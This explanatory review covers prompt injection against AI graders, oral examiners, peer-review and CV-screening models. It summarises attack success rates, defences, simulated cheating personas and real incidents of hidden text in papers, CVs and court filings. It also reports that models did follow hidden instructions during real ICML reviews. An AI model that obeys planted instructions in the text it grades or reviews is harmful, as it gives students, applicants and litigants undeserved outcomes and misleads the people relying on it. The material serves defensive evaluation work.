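| **Google Vertex** | 7% | 28% | 49% | 73% |
| **Optimised** | 14% | 3% | 14% | 2% |

Llama was never fooled with the Arena-Hard template, while Mistral almost always was. With Google's template, Llama became the weakest of the four models. A vendor that rewrites its prompt after testing a model therefore has to run the tests again.

To find the fourth template, the researchers split existing prompts into six parts, including the role, the criteria, the output format and an instruction to write an answer before judging. They changed one part at a time, kept the version that best resisted the forged reply, and repeated the process three times. The search used Chinese-to-English translations, with OpenChat as the judge.

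The paper reports that its optimised prompt consistently beats the existing templates. The prompt does beat them on Qwen and Mistral, but on OpenChat, the model used in the search, it has the highest failure rate of the four templates. It may suit Chinese-to-English translation better than the other language pairs in the final test. Similarly, a school that optimises its grading prompt on one subject could find that it works less well on another.

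### Defences that reject honest work

The eight defences show a severe trade-off between stopping attacks and preserving normal grading. Without a defence, the attacks in this test succeeded about 60% of the time on translation. The last column of the table shows how well each defence preserved normal grading. For the three detectors, this is the share of honest answers they accepted, and for the other five it is how closely the scores of honest answers matched those given without the defence.

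| Defence | Attack success | Normal grading preserved |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter for unusual text** | 28% | 43% |
| **The same filter, applied to short passages** | 22% | 40% |
| **Language model as detector** | 27% | 67% |
| **Splitting words into unusual tokens** | 17% | 30% |
| **Markers around the answer** | 61% | 93% |
| **Repeating the task after the answer** | 64% | 92% |
| **Written warning** | 62% | 93% |
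| **Separate fields for instructions and data** | 60% | 84% |

Markers, repetition and warnings barely affected honest grading, but they also did not lower the success rate of attacks. Warnings worked better on student answers, where they lowered the success rate of simple orders from 66% to 46%. Separate fields did slightly better than the table suggests, because attacks succeeded about 66% of the time in the matching test without them.

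The detectors stopped more attacks but would be unusable in a school, because even the best rejected a third of honest answers. PIGuard rejected about 0.4% in the tests on student answers. The rejection rates varied widely between the six translation directions, two of which involved Yoruba. A filter for unusual text might penalise text in a language that is rare in its training data, and perhaps also the English of students still learning it.

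### Attacks that transfer and committees that vote

Rehearsing on another model helps an attacker only if the attack *transfers*, meaning that text prepared for one model also works on another.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested this with an adaptive search for attack text. The search tries many versions, keeps the ones that work best, and changes individual tokens or paraphrases whole sentences to make new versions. It uses the judge's verdicts but doesn't need access to the judge's inner workings. The search succeeded up to 73.8% of the time on Gemma 3 4B, the most vulnerable open model, and up to 62.6% of attacks transferred from one open model to another. Because these are maximums, a typical attacker would do worse.

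RobustJudge found that attacks transferred less well to new judges. Searches that used another model's gradients or probabilities, including the method of Raina and colleagues, had a negative average corrected gain on all four judges tested. Each search had a limited budget, so a determined attacker might do better.

Attacks written by hand need no search and often work on many models. In *The Compliance Paradox*, role-play attacks succeeded on more than 70% of programs for seven of the nine graders. Role-play relies on an ability that every instruction-following model has learned, whereas a string found by search may depend on the details of one model.

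Because attacks transfer poorly between models, a school might defend against them by having several different models grade each submission and taking a majority vote. Maloyan found that a committee of seven models cut the attack success rate from 73.8% for Gemma alone to 19.3%.

The usual mathematical argument for committees doesn't fully explain this. Suppose seven judges are each fooled with probability *q*, independently of one another. The attack wins if it fools at least four, which happens with probability

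Σ (*k* = 4 to 7) C(7, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)⁷⁻ᵏ

C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of seven. If every judge were as weak as Gemma, with *q* = 0.738, the committee would be fooled about 92% of the time, more often than Gemma alone. Seven independent judges would produce the 19.3% rate if each were fooled about 35% of the time. Much of the improvement must therefore come from adding judges that resist the attack better than Gemma does, and Maloyan also attributes it to the variety of the committee. A fair comparison would include the strongest judge on its own, which might do nearly as well while running one model instead of seven.

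Attacks that transfer between judges also weaken the committee, because the judges make the same mistake. An attacker who receives the committee's final score can search for text that fools a majority instead of a single model.

For numerical grades, taking the median serves the same purpose as a majority vote. Suppose the wrong answer about the seasons contains an attack that fools one judge out of seven. Six judges give it a 1 and one gives it a 4. The average rises to about 1.4, but the median stays at 1. The attacker has to fool four judges to change the median. *How to Trick Your AI TA* proposes, but doesn't test, a version that needs less computation, in which two different models grade the answer and large disagreements are flagged. This would miss any attack that fools both models.

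### The same models on different tasks

Five models graded both the programs in *The Compliance Paradox* and the papers in *When Reject Turns into Accept*. The table shows their results side by side.

| Model | Programs: success of role-play | Papers: largest rise in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 97% | 39 points |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 92% | 82 points |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 84% | 4 points |
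| **GPT-5** | 72% | 0 points |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 30% | 0 points |

The two columns measure different things, since a score can rise by 15% without turning a rejection into an acceptance. But the contrast for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is too large for this to explain fully. Role-play worked on both models in most programs, yet they almost never accepted an extra paper.

The difference between GPT-5's results on papers and on programs may not come from the task itself. None of the 15 attacks on papers gave the model the role of a lenient teacher, although some gave it other roles. The reviewing prompt also included an instruction to be sceptical, and the hidden text came at the end of a long document. Planting the successful role-play text in the papers would show how much the choice of attack matters. Until someone does that, a vendor can't use GPT-5's results on papers as evidence that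 it grades programs safely.

False evidence also had different effects on the grading of code and papers. With Llama 3.1, programs with persuasive claims such as "all tests passed" scored 11 marks below their true mark on average, while an invented study raised the acceptance of papers by 27 points. This may be because a model can look for errors in a short program but has little information with which to check a citation, though the baselines and wording also differed.

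Some results recur in the experiments on code, papers, model outputs and written answers. Simple attack text written by a person often works better than text found by an elaborate search. Models of similar size can differ enormously in how well they resist attacks, as Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B did on papers. A grader can resist most of the attacks in a test set and still be easy to cheat, so averages over many attacks hide the one that works.

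Judges are not always harder to fool on tasks with definite answers. In RobustJudge, they were hardest to fool on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, but writing code was among the tasks where they failed most often. Running the code would have exposed many wrong answers, but the judges only read it.

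## Tests run by the builders of graders and examiners

The builder of a grader or examiner can attack the system that students will use, including the software around the model, and repeat the attack after every change. In the controlled experiments, researchers mostly attacked models through grading prompts they had set up themselves for the experiments. Such testing by the builder matters most for an examiner, because its questions affect what the candidate says next. Challen and Zilles, at the University of Illinois, tested their typed examiner with simulated students before a semester of real use and audited its grades afterwards.

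### An examiner in two parts

The Illinois examiner consists of two agents, both of which ran on GPT-5.2. The candidate talks to the *interviewer*. A hidden *evaluator* has the assignment, the rubric and the reference answers. After each message from the candidate, the evaluator compares the whole conversation with the rubric, updates its record of the candidate's progress and sends the interviewer guidance, for example to ask for more detail or move to the next topic. The interviewer receives only the transcript, this guidance, and a general description of the exam and the current topic.

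Challen and Zilles split the work between agents partly because a single agent that has to hold a natural conversation and track a rubric tends to do both badly. They also did it for security, since an interviewer that never receives the rubric can't be tricked into revealing it.

The split hides the rubric, but GPT-5.2's training already covers the seasons. It also covers one of the course's real topics, the Turing test, which measures whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The system relies on instructions to keep the interviewer from teaching such material, telling it never to give answers and to prefer open questions.

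The rubric adds another protection by accounting for how much help the candidate needed. Each criterion can be *met*, *partially met* or *not started*. Suppose one criterion for the seasons question is the Earth's tilt. A candidate who brings up the tilt when asked why July is warmer has met it. A candidate who mentions it only after a pointed question about the Earth's axis has partially met it. One who just repeats what the interviewer said gets no credit, so extracting an answer doesn't help the candidate if the evaluator applies the rule properly. The evaluator combines these judgments into a grade of Excellent, Satisfactory, Needs Improvement or Unsatisfactory.

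### Simulated students and an invented topic

Challen and Zilles tested the examiner by having language models play eleven students. Each *persona* has a prompt that describes what the student knows and how they behave. The six adversarial personas know nothing about the topic, so any grade above Unsatisfactory would be a mistake.

| Persona | Behaviour | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Good student** | Knows the material and volunteers it | Excellent |
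| **Hill-climber** | Knows the material but reveals it gradually, after general prompts | Excellent |
| **Weak student** | Cooperates but has gaps | Satisfactory |
| **Needs-improvement student** | Cooperates but has larger gaps | Needs Improvement |
| **Unsatisfactory student** | Cooperates but lacks the knowledge to pass | Unsatisfactory |
| **Answer extractor** | Demands the answer and repeats it | Unsatisfactory |
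| **Confident fabricator** | Makes up facts | Unsatisfactory |
| **Minimalist** | Replies in a word or two | Unsatisfactory |
| **Off-topic derailer** | Keeps changing the subject | Unsatisfactory |
| **Prompt injector** | Sends fake system messages | Unsatisfactory |
| **Social engineer** | Uses psychological pressure to get information or a better grade | Unsatisfactory |

Tests on the real course topics were flawed because the model playing the student already knew the material. A model playing a student who has never heard of the Turing test may accidentally reveal something true about it. If that persona then gets a better grade than expected, the tester can't tell whether it fooled the examiner or earned the grade.

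A model can't forget what it learned in training, so its knowledge continues to shape its answers when it plays a beginner. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the *competence paradox*. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied the problem in a teacher-training tool where models play primary-school pupils with fixed misconceptions. They collected moments when a simulated pupil had shown too much knowledge, then replayed them. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat again showed too much knowledge in 62% of replays when given only the teacher's question, and in 70% to 90% when also given the earlier conversation. In a science lesson, the earlier conversation raised the rate from 22% to between 33% and 47%.

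Those rates would be much lower for an average reply, because Xu and colleagues chose moments when a model had already failed. But the rates rose as conversations got longer, which is a problem for anyone testing an examiner, because those tests are long conversations. With the conversation included, GPT-5.5 showed too much knowledge slightly more often at high reasoning effort than with reasoning switched off.

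Challen and Zilles invented a topic, the "Korvath Procedure", that appears in no model's training data, so each persona could draw only on the facts in its prompt. The procedure is a method for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself, with a fictional inventor and 2011 paper, as well as components, metrics and a condition for passing. The exam on it runs in the real system, with the same grading scale and the same kind of rubric as student exams.

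The invented topic also makes the interviewer's job easier in one respect, because an interviewer with no knowledge of the Korvath Procedure can't explain it. The answer extractor therefore had a harder task than a student who asks the same interviewer about the Turing test. Its failure is good evidence that the reference material stayed hidden, but weak evidence that the interviewer would refuse to teach a topic covered in its training. To test that, people could try to extract answers on a real topic, and the tester could search the transcripts for facts that the interviewer mentioned first. This check works even if the candidates know the subject.

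Simulated students can also be too easy to recognise. *Beyond the Resumé* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, calls it *applicant-hacking* when simulated applicants reveal which type they are playing, so the judge can identify the type without weighing the evidence. The study instructed the applicants to answer only what the interviewer asked, and had a second model edit each reply, without seeing the question, to remove knowledge the applicant shouldn't have.

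A simulated student who attempts prompt injection with fake system messages is easy to spot, whereas a real student might answer honestly for ten minutes before trying anything. Comparing a simulation with human data can help show whether it is realistic. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) did this, showing that its simulated interviews reflected findings from human studies of AI interviewers. Challen and Zilles had no such comparison for their simulated cheats, and they acknowledge that their personas are archetypes and don't cover the full range of real students.

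### No failures in 619 checks

Besides comparing the final grades, software checked every turn of the simulated conversations. It checked that the evaluator had enough evidence for each criterion it marked as met, didn't leave a topic too early, and didn't end the exam before covering every topic. It also searched the interviewer's messages for phrases from the reference material, and checked that the interviewer steered the candidate back to the topic and didn't give in to requests for the answer. Across the eleven personas, all 619 checks passed and every final grade was correct.

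Challen and Zilles revised the examiner until it behaved as they wanted, so development could end only with a clean result. That result doesn't estimate how the examiner would handle an attack they hadn't used while revising it. To estimate that, they would have needed to hold back some personas and test with them after the revisions were complete.

The test was smaller than its 619 checks suggest. There were about 56 checks per persona, and checks within one conversation aren't independent, because an interviewer that refuses to reveal the answer in one turn will probably refuse in the next. For judging whether a cheat can get a better grade, the sample is the six adversarial personas.

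The checks were more useful for catching new errors, such as the mid-semester misgrading of the weaker personas. Challen and Zilles had noticed that the evaluator ended conversations before capable students had a chance to earn the top grade. They changed only the rule for when to stop, but this also shifted the weaker personas' grades.

### What real attempts revealed

The course's eleven students completed 41 attempts on three assignments. The work was voluntary and didn't count towards their course grades. The examiner awarded 20 grades of Excellent, 10 of Satisfactory, 5 of Needs Improvement and 5 of Unsatisfactory. One attempt received no grade because of a technical failure. The instructor read none of the transcripts during the semester. No student asked for a regrade, but that is poor evidence that the grades were right, because students rarely complain about a grade that is too high.

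After the semester, Challen and Zilles had Claude Fable 5, a model from a different company, grade the attempts again from the transcripts and the rubric, without seeing the original grades. It gave the same grade in 35% of the 40 cases that could be compared and came within one level in 80%. The live examiner had given 20 top grades and Claude Fable 5 gave 2, so at least 18 of the 26 disagreements were top grades that the second grader lowered.

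The second grader was a different model from the live evaluator, and it read the finished conversation all at once, whereas the evaluator had built up its grade message by message. To separate the effects of these two differences, Challen and Zilles repeated the regrading with GPT-5.2, the model behind the live examiner. The two retrospective graders agreed exactly on 65% of attempts and were within one level of each other on all but one attempt. Each matched the live grades only about a third of the time. Most of the disagreement with the live grades therefore came from the method of grading.

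The main cause was that the live evaluator often marked a criterion as met when the student supplied the missing fact in answer to a detailed question from the interviewer. The rubric allowed only partial credit for such prompted answers.

The audit doesn't prove that the stricter grades were correct. Both researchers regraded ten attempts without seeing the machine's grades, and they gave the same grade on only six. On one attempt they were two levels apart, partly because they combined the topic grades differently. The researcher who had written the rubric graded about as strictly as the two retrospective models, while the other was more lenient than both. The evidence that the examiner departed from the rubric writer's intentions is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular student got the wrong grade.

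Challen and Zilles used the finding to create a twelfth persona, the *prompted knower*, who knows everything but volunteers nothing and gives one fact per question. Under the rubric, this student should get at most Satisfactory, but the live examiner gave it Excellent, with every criterion met. The test also revealed part of the cause. When the candidate was terse, the evaluator put terms from the reference material into its guidance to the interviewer, despite the intended separation between the two agents. The interviewer then gave the candidate the kind of help that should have reduced its credit.

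None of the original eleven personas could have revealed this over-grading, which helped people who knew the material but waited for questions. The minimalist is just as terse but has no facts to give, and the hill-climber has the facts but volunteers them after general prompts. The adversarial personas tested whether someone who knew nothing could get a good grade by cheating, but ordinary students triggered this fault apparently without trying to manipulate the examiner.

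A dishonest student who half knows the material could use the same fault deliberately, by giving short replies and waiting for a question that contains the missing term. This student would probably be a harder test than any of the six original cheats, who all start with no knowledge. A persona like this would be easy to add to the test set, because its prompt can include any chosen part of the invented topic.

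A retrospective grader gave the prompted knower Needs Improvement. That respects the limit, although it seems harsh for a student who answered every question correctly. Challen and Zilles now plan to calculate the official grade from a second reading of the whole transcript and to use the live grades only to steer the conversation. The instructor would review disagreements between the two. In the audited sample, that would mean reviewing 26 of 40 attempts, which saves little work. Reviewing only the attempts where the grades differed by more than one level would reduce that to eight.

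### A regression set for a quiz grader

Saved tests are simpler for a grader of written answers, because the answers don't change in response to the grader. Tuszynski (2026), in *Building an AI Assessment System*, describes the set he uses for the quiz grader on his site, mpt.solutions. It contains 72 answers to introductory statistics questions, each with the verdict a reliable grader should return: "correct", "partial" or "incorrect". Twelve are attacks, two each of six types: orders, claims of authority, role-play, restated rubrics, misleading formatting and pleas for sympathy. None of the twelve contains any correct statistics, so the right verdict is always "incorrect".

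A *regression test* reruns saved cases after a change and looks for any that used to pass and now fail. The software described in *Your LLM Judge Needs a Test Suite* compares two runs case by case and can block a new version of the grader if it finds such a failure. Two runs of an unchanged grader can differ by a case or two, so a single new failure may be noise, but several of the same kind probably indicate a real change. The saved cases use verdicts instead of scores because a drop in score from 7.2 to 6.9 would be hard to interpret.

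On its first full run, the grader marked 69 of the 72 answers correctly. The other three were partly correct answers that it marked "incorrect", so no wrong answer received credit.

Tuszynski compared two prompts. The hardened prompt puts the student's answer between tags, labels it as untrusted, and warns that orders, claims of authority and appeals do not satisfy any criterion. The plain prompt just tells the model to grade against the rubric. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted all 12 attacks with either prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, resisted all 12 with the hardened prompt and 11 with the plain one, where an attack that restated the rubric succeeded.

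Tuszynski concludes that the hardened prompt protects the smaller model. That may be true, but the evidence is a single answer. If the prompt made no difference and one of Haiku's 24 gradings went wrong by chance, the error would fall in the plain-prompt run half the time. A better test would submit many different restated rubrics with each prompt.

The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that a grader resists all *n* attacks is

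(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A grader that passes all 12 attacks could still have a true failure rate as high as about 22% (*p* ≈ 0.22, a one-sided 95% confidence limit). Each type of attack has only two examples, for which the limit is 78%, so the set can't show that a grader resists any particular type. For the six adversarial personas in Illinois, counted as one trial each, the limit is 39%. A tester would need 59 passes in a row to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

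Running the same 12 attacks 25 times would produce 300 results, but they wouldn't satisfy the formula's assumptions because they would only measure how consistently the grader handles those 12 texts. The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the set. It would cover everything students might try only if Tuszynski had drawn the attacks at random from that range, but he wrote them himself.

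A builder who writes both the defence and the attacks tends to test what the defence already anticipates. The hardened prompt mentions orders, authority and appeals, and at least half of the 12 attacks are of those kinds. This overlap is harmless when checking whether a new version has lost an old protection, but it seriously limits what the tests can show about how well the grader will withstand students, who may try attacks the builder didn't think of.

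The ordinary answers have a similar limitation, because one person seems to have written all 60 in a single session, although *Your LLM Judge Needs a Test Suite* recommends collecting real answers before inventing any. They therefore reflect that person's idea of how students write and what deserves partial credit. Real use can gradually correct this. If a student finds a new trick, Tuszynski adds it as case 73, much as the Illinois audit led to the prompted knower.

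### Limiting the damage in code

Because no test set covers every attack, builders also try to limit what a successful one can do. In the design described in *Grading Written Answers with an LLM, Properly*, the model never chooses a score. It judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and ordinary code calculates the score from weights that the teacher has set:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The code ignores any criterion the model invents and counts any the model leaves out as not met.

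The seasons rubric could give a weight of 2 to the tilt and 1 each to more direct sunlight and longer days. The mistaken answer about the oval orbit meets none of these criteria, so it scores 0. An attack that gets the model to mark only the longer days as met raises the score to a quarter of the maximum. To get full marks, the attack has to change all three judgments, whereas it would have to change only one if the grader returned a single number.

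Asking for three separate judgments gives less protection than it seems to, because the model returns them all in one reply, and a planted instruction that it follows can change all three. Judging each criterion in a separate call would help somewhat, but the results still wouldn't be independent, since every call would contain the same planted text. This design is also vulnerable to answers that restate the rubric, because they contain a matching sentence for each criterion.

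The more dependable benefit is that every undeserved point comes with a specific claim that a teacher can check, while a score of 4 out of 4 alone gives the teacher much less to check. For example, if the record shows that the answer explained the longer days, but the answer never mentions them, the teacher can easily see the error.

Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, built several safeguards into a grader for notebooks, which combine code, results and written analysis. Before the model reads a submission, software removes invisible control characters and replaces any copies of the markers that separate student work from instructions. After the model replies, the software forces the reply into a fixed format and moves any score outside the permitted range to the nearest allowed value. Staff review every score before students see it.

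The range limit would reduce a 40 on the seasons quiz to a 4, but it would not catch a 4 given to a wrong answer. Staff would have to catch that themselves. They can check every submission in a course with 24 students, but in a larger course they may start with the scores that the model labels as low-confidence, as Hajizada and colleagues suggest. The same model produces both the score and the confidence label, so an attack that raises the score could also produce a high-confidence label and move the submission to the end of the review queue.

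An interview system can limit what each of its parts reads. *CoMAI* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for university admissions interviews, with separate agents that ask questions, check replies for attacks, score them and write the final report. A fixed program controls the order, so a candidate can't get the system to skip the security check. The scoring agent never receives the candidate's CV, so an instruction hidden there can't reach it directly. But the agents that write the questions and the report do receive the CV, and the report includes recommendations about the candidate.

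Sun and colleagues report full protection against prompt injection, but like the other perfect results, this covers only the attacks that the builders tried. The security agent can respond to a suspicious reply by issuing a warning, giving the lowest score or ending the interview. The harsher responses would seriously harm an honest applicant who was flagged by mistake.

### A voice exam without an attack test

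Some builders use an examiner to give real grades without reporting any attack tests. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, describe a spoken final exam that 73 students at New York University took over two semesters. They discuss three ways to cheat, all of which concern where the answers come from: rehearsed answers, live coaching by another AI system, and a helper in the room. They report no test in which anyone tried to manipulate the examiner or the graders, and they mention prompt injection only as a topic the examiner may ask students about.

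As in Illinois, faults with security consequences appeared during ordinary use. The examiner was prompted to choose one of eight case studies at random, but in the first week it chose the same case in six of seven exams. After Ipeirotis and Rizakos removed that case, the examiner chose another in 14 of the next 22. A student who can predict the case can prepare for it and tell others. In the second semester, code chose the case instead, and no case appeared in more than 8 of the 37 exams.

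The examiner also tended to ask several questions at once and to change a question when a student asked to hear it again. For fairness to students, the grading prompt includes an instruction to credit an answer to any version of the question. A student could exploit this by asking for repetitions until an easier version came up. Simulated students like those in Illinois could test this cheaply, since grading costs less than a dollar per exam.

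Three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) grade each transcript separately, read one another's reasons and revise their scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos send an exam to a person if Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than one point out of 20, or if Gemini is more than two points from the midpoint between them:

|*C* − *G*| > 1 or |*M* − (*C* + *G*)/2| > 2

*C*, *G* and *M* are the scores from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. The rule selected one of the 37 exams in the second semester.

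Whether an exam is reviewed depends only on the differences between the three models' scores. If a candidate's trick raises all three scores by four points, the differences stay the same and nobody reviews the exam. A trick that raises only one model's score is more likely to trigger a review, unless the other models raise theirs when they revise in light of that model's reasons. In the first semester, the instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 exams, which gave them a chance to notice a badly inflated score. On a larger course, people could grade a random sample, including exams on which the three models agree.

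## Manipulation observed in real use

Outside experiments, the best-documented attempts to manipulate AI judgments come from scientific publishing. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, contained hidden text telling AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The text was in white or tiny type, and a chatbot could read it if a reviewer gave it the file. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* directly confirmed one example, in which the text appeared just below the abstract.

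Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the known phrases and found them in 18 papers, all on arXiv, the preprint site that Nikkei Asia had examined. Searches of four other preprint sites and published papers found none. Ten of the 18 hidden prompts asked for a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial faults to mention. Many were identical, which suggests to Lin that authors copied them from one another. Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações* traces the trend to a November 2024 social-media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested hidden text as protection against harsh AI reviews.

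### The authors' defence

According to CLOVA (2025), a company blog, a researcher at KAIST in South Korea admitted that the practice was inappropriate and withdrew a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice. According to iAfrica, the professor argued that the text countered "lazy reviewers" who use AI even though conferences forbid it.

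The defence is right about some of the rules, but not every reviewer who used AI was breaking one. ICML barred its 2025 reviewers from writing reviews with language models. Lin notes that Elsevier prohibited AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it.

The wording is a bigger problem for the defence. A trap has to produce a recognisable sign of AI use, but a person who liked the paper could also write a favourable review. The three texts that outlined a review would have made AI use harder to notice, since a review with a few minor criticisms looks more natural than praise alone. An author whose trap worked would also have had to report a review that helped the paper. Lin suggests that a genuine trap would ask for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper.

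Protection against a careless AI review is a more plausible and more sympathetic motive, but the texts were requests for a favorable verdict rather than a fair one. Lin doesn't guess at each author's intentions and calls the practice "questionable research practice", a category less serious than outright fraud.

### Responses from conferences and publishers

ICML took a stricter position in a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* on 11 July 2025. It considers hidden text that seeks a favourable review to be scientific misconduct, even if the reviewer breaks the rules by using AI. It compares this to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. ICML does allow hidden text meant to detect AI use.

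By then ICML had chosen its papers. It found "a handful" of cases among them but let the acceptances stand because the conference was about a week away. It reported the authors to its oversight committee and board. The acceptances alone don't show that the text worked. ICML would also have to know whether the reviewers had used a model and how those papers would have fared without the text.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that the organisers of ICML 2026 hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, telling a language model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. They then searched for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and checked each match by hand.

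ICML found 795 reviews, by 506 people, containing harmless phrases that hidden text had told models to add. It deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. This is strong evidence that models read and followed hidden text during real peer review, but it doesn't show that an author's hidden text would have raised a score. Awarding an undeserved mark conflicts with the reviewing task in a way that adding a harmless phrase doesn't, and the frontier models in the Wharton experiments mostly resisted instructions to award one.

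The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people whom ICML allowed to use AI for some purposes, so the share among those who had promised not to use it must be higher. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that the trap mainly catches careless users, since a reviewer could find the text or rewrite the model's output.

Traps make attacks harder to count, because finding a hidden instruction in a manuscript doesn't establish who put it there. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that the organisers of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also planted hidden text. One reviewer, Sören Auer, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had written the text. He reversed the decision after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading other reviewers' discussions online.

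According to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from one of its biomechanics journals after the authors confirmed inserting hidden instructions for an AI reviewer. The case came to light in November 2026. A publisher can retract a paper for such an attempt without proof that a reviewer's chatbot ever read the instructions.

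Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) covers the retraction and a search by Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University. Brown looked for the word "ignore" in a preprint and found a tiny instruction inside a figure, in the same colour as the graph. The instruction asked for a balanced review with a good conclusion, which is subtler than most of the 2025 texts. Brown said the journal version didn't contain it.

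Testing the flagged papers now would not show whether the hidden text worked. Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* reports that ChatGPT, given one of them, identified it as known for its hidden text and criticised the authors. When the instruction was slightly reworded, the review became much more enthusiastic. Both results depend on information about the scandal that no model could have had in early 2025.

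### Hidden text in CVs

The largest count comes from hiring. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company that employs one of the researchers and uses their detectors in its products. The main detector looked for text too small or faint for a person to see, then used a language model to judge whether that text was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%.

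In more than 90% of the CVs that the study counts as prompt injection, the hidden text contained no instructions. It listed skills, job requirements or invented experience, which mislead a screening system about the applicant's qualifications. Applying the published percentages to the two sets of CVs gives about 140 CVs with instructions, or one in 1,400. Hidden keywords also appeared in CVs from 2019, before screening with language models was common, so much of what the study calls prompt injection is an older trick against keyword searches.

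The study can't show whether any of the manipulation worked, because Zhang and colleagues had no records of hiring decisions and deliberately avoided testing the attacks on live systems. They suggest that hidden keywords may be more reliable than instructions because many systems first sort a CV into fields such as skills and education, a step that would discard any instructions. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites this hypothesis as a finding of the study.

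Even the 1% figure is uncertain. Manual checks by Zhang and colleagues suggest that about 14% of the flagged CVs were false alarms, which would lower the rate to roughly 0.9%. The detector may also have missed cases, which is why they call 1% a lower bound. They checked 100 CVs that two detectors had cleared and found no hidden text, but by the same calculation that applies to a grader with a perfect test record, up to 3% of the cleared CVs could still contain it. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from slightly below 1% to nearly 4%.

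According to the abstract, the practice has increased noticeably in the past one to two years. In the longer-running set of CVs, however, the rate rose from 0.6–0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

### Court filings

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself in Connecticut hid white text in his court filings that told any AI model to side with him. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* summarises the decision of 6 August 2026. The text had no effect, because the state's courts don't use AI to review filings and the judge read a printed copy before denying the motion. The judge still penalised the attempt by requiring the man to file on paper in future.

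Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* credits the discovery to a court worker who noticed odd spacing, while Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* says the judge saw the text on a printout. Elliott called the hidden text an "audit" to reveal whether the court used AI. The audit had the same flaw as the researchers' trap, because a ruling in his favour would not have shown whether a model or the judge had agreed with him. According to National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It*, he also kept hiding messages after the court warned him.

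In May 2026 a labour judge in Parauapebas, Brazil, fined two lawyers who had hidden an instruction in a worker's claim for unpaid overtime. The text told AI to contest the claim superficially and not to challenge the documents. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* reports that Galileu, the AI tool used by Brazil's labour courts, raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. The judge set the fine at 10% of the value of the claim, about 84,000 reais.

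The lawyers denied trying to manipulate the court and said they wanted to protect their client from AI, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. The wording of the instruction partly supports their denial. The instruction was to contest the claim badly, and contesting a claim is the defendant's job, so it suits a tool used by the employer's lawyers better than one used by the judge, although the judge thought it could have been aimed at either. Targeting the employer's lawyers would still be an attempt to sabotage the other side's work.

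The worker won part of his claim, but not because of the hidden text. The judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings, according to *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Prompt injection in tribunale* reports that the employer never answered the claim, so there was no defence for the hidden text to weaken.

Other Brazilian courts have since imposed similar fines. PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) describes one in the state of Paraíba in June. *Moraes multa advogado por usar comando oculto de IA em petição* (Freitas and Ramalho, 2026) reports another at the Supreme Court in October. In November, RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) covered a fine at the same court, which may be the same case. The fines show that courts found the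 hidden text, but they don't establish whether a model followed it.

### Coursework

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a student raising a course grade by manipulating an automated grader. When hidden text in education makes the news, it is usually teachers who have hidden it. Dagens' *Professor’s secret AI trap catches 32 students* reports that a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi hid an instruction in an exam question telling chatbots to mention Madagascar. He said that 32 of 35 students handed in answers that mentioned it, though nobody has independently checked the original files.

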